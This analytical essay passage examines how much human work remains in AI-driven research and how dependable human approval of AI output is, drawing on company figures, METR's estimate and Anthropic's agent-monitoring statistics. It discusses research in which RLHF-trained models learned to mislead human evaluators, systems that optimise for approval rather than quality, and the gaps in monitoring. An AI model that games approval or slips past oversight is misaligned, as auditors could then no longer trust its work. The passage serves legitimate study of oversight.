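AI companies have also begun to publish figures on how much of their own research still needs people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, among the tasks its agents completed successfully for the company's researchers, over half of those that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so it probably covers work that is easier to check than average.

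The figure also doesn't show how much work is left to people, because an intervention could be one sentence or an hour of debugging. If an eight-hour task takes 20 minutes to explain, 10 minutes to correct halfway through, and 30 minutes to check, the researcher spends one hour and saves seven. If she also has to watch the agent for four hours to know when to correct it, she saves less than half as much. OpenAI doesn't report how long its researchers spent explaining, watching, correcting, or checking.

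Anthropic rates how much AI contributes to each part of its research and development, using a scale that Epoch AI devised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main levels:

| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, with no AI involvement |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
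| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do about it, then builds, tests and deploys the solution |

In August 2026, Claude was at the "leads" level for 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. Anthropic's own models made the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. The ratings could be too generous to Claude, though Anthropic might also want to avoid appearing to lose control of its research. Such records would also tend to miss some human contributions, since a researcher who drops a bad idea on the way to work may never write it down.

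A more independent estimate came out in November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent about eleven weeks examining data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI use, but called that number very uncertain. Staff said they mostly used AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

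Anthropic's employees had guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Amdahl's law shows how individuals could work much faster while the company gains less. If AI made about 55 percent of the original work 12 times faster and left the other 45 percent unchanged, the whole would go twice as fast. The real relationship is surely more complicated, since progress also depends on computing power and on how much each new idea is worth.

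METR's own estimate may be too high because its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, where AI improves fastest. Outsiders can't examine the evidence closely because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also wrote that METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

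### Shrinking, moving or growing

The best reason to expect the human part to shrink is that it has been shrinking. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours to help researchers from other teams with technical problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Agents had taken over work that had needed a knowledgeable person a year earlier.

AI may also be improving at judgment itself. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, the best model's choice of what to do next in a research session beat the human's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a smaller decision than choosing which question to study, and the summary says that people are still better at choosing problems and recognising dead ends. But people would once have counted choosing the next step as part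 of the human remainder too.

The human part could also shrink suddenly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which neighbouring steps done by AI can be joined into a chain. Suppose AI can do the first and third steps of a job but not the second. A person has to check the first step, do the second, and check the third. If AI learns to do the second step as well, she can check only the final result, which saves her that step and one check. Consistent with the model, the paper's data show that AI-run steps cluster together, and that AI does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered. But checking a long chain only at the end can let more errors through, so the saving is real only if the final check is as good as the two it replaced.

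Checking doesn't have to grow with output either. An organisation can have experts grade a sample of AI answers, then release similar answers without review if the error rate is low enough. A sample of a given size is about as informative for ten million similar answers as for ten thousand. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) calculates how many evaluations such a rule needs. The number rises with the inverse square of the margin between the system's error rate and the highest rate the organisation will accept. If the limit is 5 percent, a system with a 4 percent error rate needs about four times as many evaluations as one with a 3 percent rate. Automating more of the work doesn't necessarily reduce the number needed. The method also needs experts who agree on what counts as an error, and new samples whenever the questions or the system change.

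The human part may instead stay the same size but move to the beginning and end of the work. Gans and Goldfarb's model predicts this if machines are worst at framing and acceptance. OpenAI's figures partly support this view. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, and people set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to release a system. Sumner and Carlini spent their time in much the same way while Sumner's agents translated Bun and Carlini's wrote a compiler.

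The study by He and colleagues also contains a hint of this. With AI, managers submitted about 86 percent more changes, while engineers submitted 27 to 42 percent more, depending on their level. A manager who knows what the product needs but has no time to program may now be able to have AI build it. However, the study included only 42 managers, and a large percentage increase is easier for people who submitted very few changes before.

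But freed time doesn't automatically go where it is most valuable. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the worker spends it on her remaining tasks. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers used it to produce more changes, but the typical reviewer commented on no more of them than before. The company had set a target for changes but not for reviewing. Deciding which changes to accept became more important, but attention to it did not increase to match.

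Third, the human part may grow because people commission more work when each project takes less of their time. If a project takes 28 hours of human time instead of 100, an organisation that takes on five times as many projects needs 140 hours for every 100 it used to need. People would do a smaller share of each project but work longer weeks. Developers already show signs of this. After adopting AI, those in He and colleagues' study were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. These measures overstate any increase in working hours, since every extra change leaves a timestamp.

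The growth in people's work stops when they run out of time or patience, and after that more of the output goes unexamined. This had begun to happen with code reviews and probably with new apps, which compete for a limited number of users. In hours worked, the evidence from software fits a combination of the first and third possibilities, in which people's share of each piece of work falls while their total work rises somewhat. It is weak evidence about transit design or explanation, where nobody has published comparable measurements and fewer people could rely on tests to catch what they didn't read.

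People review only a small share of cases when Anthropic monitors its own agents. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitors screened every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reached a person.

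The human remainder here is one flagged transcript in 2,000, which works only if the automated ranking puts the serious cases at the top. People could test the ranking by also reading a random 50 of the other flagged transcripts each week. If one in 1,000 of those other transcripts contained something serious, people would find two or three such cases a year, while the ranking would miss about 100 every week.

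## Does a narrow human role keep models of people out of the system?

When people make only a few of the decisions, they usually still decide whether to accept the finished work. Their approval protects them only if they gave it because the work is good. In Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example, a team runs its AI system in isolation on data about a made-up city, and then on data about a stranger one. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and statistics. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust these designs more if the system had no human model.

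They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures that stand in for it, such as approval after a limited look. A system that has learned to predict approval can raise it by improving the design or by making the design look better, and an auditor who judges by looking can't easily tell which it did. They compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject. As her score goes up, it becomes a worse measure of what she knows.

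### What an approval is worth

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, shows how much difference this can make. The figures in the table are invented. Both systems make good designs half the time, and the auditor approves 90 percent of the good ones.

| | Bad designs the auditor approves | Chance that an approved design is good |
|---|---|---|
| The system knows nothing about approval | 10% | 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90% |
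| The system has learned what wins approval | 60% | 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60% |

Approval multiplies the odds that a design is good by nine in the first case and by only 1.5 in the second.

But a system that understands people may also make good designs more often. If 80 percent of the second system's designs are good, an approved one is good 86 percent of the time. If the first system, which knows nothing about riders, makes good designs only 20 percent of the time, an approved one is good 69 percent of the time. A team could therefore reasonably prefer the system that models people, but the team's confidence would rest mostly on a prior belief that the system designs well, which the audit was supposed to test.

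### Two easy tests

Dividing the work keeps the audit independent only if the system doesn't learn about the auditors in some other way, such as through the choice of subtasks. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles contain a little information about the people who set them. Much of this is harmless. For example, a rule that nobody should wait more than 12 minutes gives information about riders, not about what an auditor overlooks. A subtask such as "write a summary that will persuade the board" is much more dangerous.

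Tests can also reflect how auditors behave. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings or on an automatic imitation of them. In one experiment, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write their own tests. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests available.

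Those two tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness and 0.63 between the students' own verdicts. The tests were therefore a small model of human judgment, although they contained only programming problems. After training, the model's programs were correct only slightly more often, but the students approved them 14.3 percentage points more often. Among the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students accepted 29.6 percent of the wrong programs before training and 47.9 percent after.

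These numbers are probably not typical. According to Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the training software cut off about a third of the programming problems partway through. It also limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, but they reran one in which the model answered questions about long stories. The original software had shortened the stories so much that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the model that assigned the rewards never saw the stories.

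After they corrected this and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. It had not improved accuracy in the original set-up. They didn't repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But their result suggests a condition on Kumar and Garrabrant's argument. The reward still came from a model of human preferences, but once that model could see the story, giving the right answer was a good way to earn a high reward. An answer is most likely to look good without being good when the judge lacks the information to tell the difference.

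People in a narrow role step in at only a few points and may see very little at each one. *Observation Interference* (2024) cites a proof by Lang and colleagues that when people see only part of what a system does, training on their feedback can reward it for appearing to do better than it did and for spending effort on impressing them. A transit board that reads a two-page summary, for example, sees only part of the system's work. Having people make fewer decisions gives a system fewer chances to learn what they miss, but they need enough information for each decision.

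An AI grader trained on human text or ratings doesn't avoid the problem. As with rubrics, an auditor who shares the grader's blind spots won't find the faults the grader missed.

### Approved at the twentieth attempt

Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that leaving human models out doesn't fully solve the problem. If auditors find a flaw in a design, the team will probably reject it, debug the system and try again. Over several rounds, this favours designs whose flaws the auditors don't notice.

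Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system's method is equally likely to be sound, producing only good designs, or unsound, producing only bad ones. The auditor approves 90 percent of good designs and 10 percent of bad ones. If she approves the first design, the method is 90 percent likely to be sound. But suppose the team adjusts details after each rejection without changing the method, and makes up to 20 attempts. An unsound method will then win approval at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent, while a sound one is almost certain to. Someone who hears only that the auditor eventually approved a design should put the chance that the method is sound at about 53 percent. The team can keep people from treating this approval like approval on the first attempt by reporting every rejection and having someone new audit the final design.

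Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure much weaker than the pressure inside training, which acts more often. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, so 20 rounds of verdicts can pass on at most 20 bits about the auditor, while training on a million human comparisons could pass on up to a million. But written reasons for a rejection carry far more than one bit each, and a team can hardly debug a system without them.

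### Garrabrant and Shah

Debate and amplification keep each human judgment small, but Kumar and Garrabrant classify both as methods with human modelling built in. They add that some of the technical results might still apply if a purely algorithmic judge replaced the person. For example, a program could judge the last step of the prime-counting game.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, disagreed with Garrabrant about how much these methods teach a system about people. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is an edited transcript of their February 2021 discussion. Shah argued that the amount of human modelling depends mainly on the task, not on where the feedback comes from. He thought amplification could produce a very capable physics system that knew little about people and wasn't trying to manipulate them.

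Garrabrant replied that people in such a scheme oversee the reasoning as well as supply physics knowledge, and their oversight brings in information about them even when the task doesn't. Shah found this plausible. He said feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, but feedback on how the system reached them will contain a lot of information about whoever gives it. He guessed that this might increase the information about people tenfold in physics, a figure he admitted to making up, and by 1 percent in sales or marketing.

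Because of this distinction, having people approve every small step of a decomposed task can put more information about them into the system than having them judge only the result. But Shah thought that giving up feedback on the process would lose much of the reason for using these methods. In his summary of the discussion, the main argument against avoiding human models is that it rules out human oversight of the system's reasoning, and such oversight could make the system much safer. For example, a bus network that scores well for reasons nobody has examined might fail in a city unlike those in its tests.

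Garrabrant's reason for avoiding human models had also changed since 2019. He now emphasised how hard it is to monitor a system's thinking. If a system that draws up timetables isn't supposed to think about people's psychology, any sign that it is thinking about the board members is a warning. If it is allowed to model them, monitors have to tell honest attempts to help from manipulation, and he had no hope of doing that reliably. Monitors could apply this to a divided task by forbidding most parts to model people and closely watching the few that must.

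Neither persuaded the other about priorities. Garrabrant thought the two approaches had different risks and that both deserved work, especially the neglected one. Shah thought a successful path with very little human modelling was much less likely to exist, and wanted more work on oversight, though he did favour steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He also doubted that a system far more capable than any human would stay ignorant of people, since one with goals of its own might seek resources and start learning about the people who had them.

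In *rohinmshah's shortform*, Shah compares AI help with research to hiring. An employer wants people who are more competent than she is, and accepts the risk of hiring someone whose work looks good only because she is bad at evaluating it. He thinks this risk is more severe with AI, but that it doesn't change his overall approach. The comparison is a fair reminder that people rarely get a fully independent audit. Employees know their managers' tastes very well, and companies still get useful work from them. But companies also eventually see whether products sell and bridges stand, which corrects some of the managers' mistakes about which work to approve.

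### Systems that have read what people write

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI system trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Today's leading systems are language models trained on enormous amounts of human text, so the proposal to keep knowledge of people out of the whole system is largely no longer practical for them.

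Christiano had already doubted that hiding such knowledge would work. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information*, a 2021 post, he considered systems that learn to predict what a person would say instead of answering honestly. A system with no information about people couldn't reuse a human model to do this. But he thought some information would inevitably leak in practice, since anything people make reveals something about how they think. Training a system to answer people's questions also gives it enough information to work out how they see the world. He was uneasy about any method whose safety depends on hiding fixed facts from an increasingly sophisticated system, which he called "security through obscurity". He would return to the idea only if other approaches failed.

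It would also be hard to confirm that a system knew nothing about people. A commenter on the post described training a model so that an adversary can't extract the hidden facts from its internal calculations. This works when the adversary doesn't already know the facts, because any success must then come from the model. But if the adversary learns what people are like during its own training, its correct answers may reveal nothing about the model.

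Knowledge of people in the system doesn't ruin every check, however. A language model that has read thousands of books on persuasion can't use them to get a false proof past Lean or a higher score from AlphaEvolve's evaluator, which scores programs by calculation. For these parts, it matters whether the check depends on human judgment, not whether the system understands people. Wen and colleagues found some evidence for this. A model they trained on actual correctness, instead of an imitation of human approval, misled people far less often when it was wrong. Both versions had learned from human text, so the difference came from the reward, although that test shares some of the original set-up's weaknesses.

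### What independence costs

Dividing a task therefore makes the audit more independent for some parts and leaves the problem concentrated in the others.

| Who or what judges the work | Is the final human audit independent? | What it means for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks results against a requirement that people set in advance | Yes, as far as anything the program selects for | It covers only what people can state in advance |
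| A program scores many candidates, and people see the best few | Mostly, unless the score imitates the auditors' taste | The search throws away designs whose merits the score misses |
| A grader that learned from human judgments scores the candidates | No, because the grader may share the auditors' blind spots | It can cover explanations and other work that has no other score |
| People judge the reasoning step by step, as in debate or amplification | Only partly, because training also teaches the system how its judges think | People can catch bad reasoning behind good results |

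Keeping models of people out of a system limits it most in the tasks that most need human judgment. A system that designs timetables doesn't need a model of the auditors, but one that explains mathematics to students needs a model of the students. It still doesn't need to be trained on the approval of the particular people who will decide whether its explanations are any good.

This suggests dividing the people as well as the work. Some can supply preferences while the system is learning, and others, whose verdicts never enter training, can judge the result. Both groups are human and will share many blind spots, so the second group needs evidence beyond its own impressions. For explanations, it could use the test in which readers try to prove a related result. For bus routes, a transit agency could run one of the proposed routes for a year and count the passengers. A persuasive summary can't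 change that count, but the agency would have to wait a year for the answer and could learn about only one route at a time.
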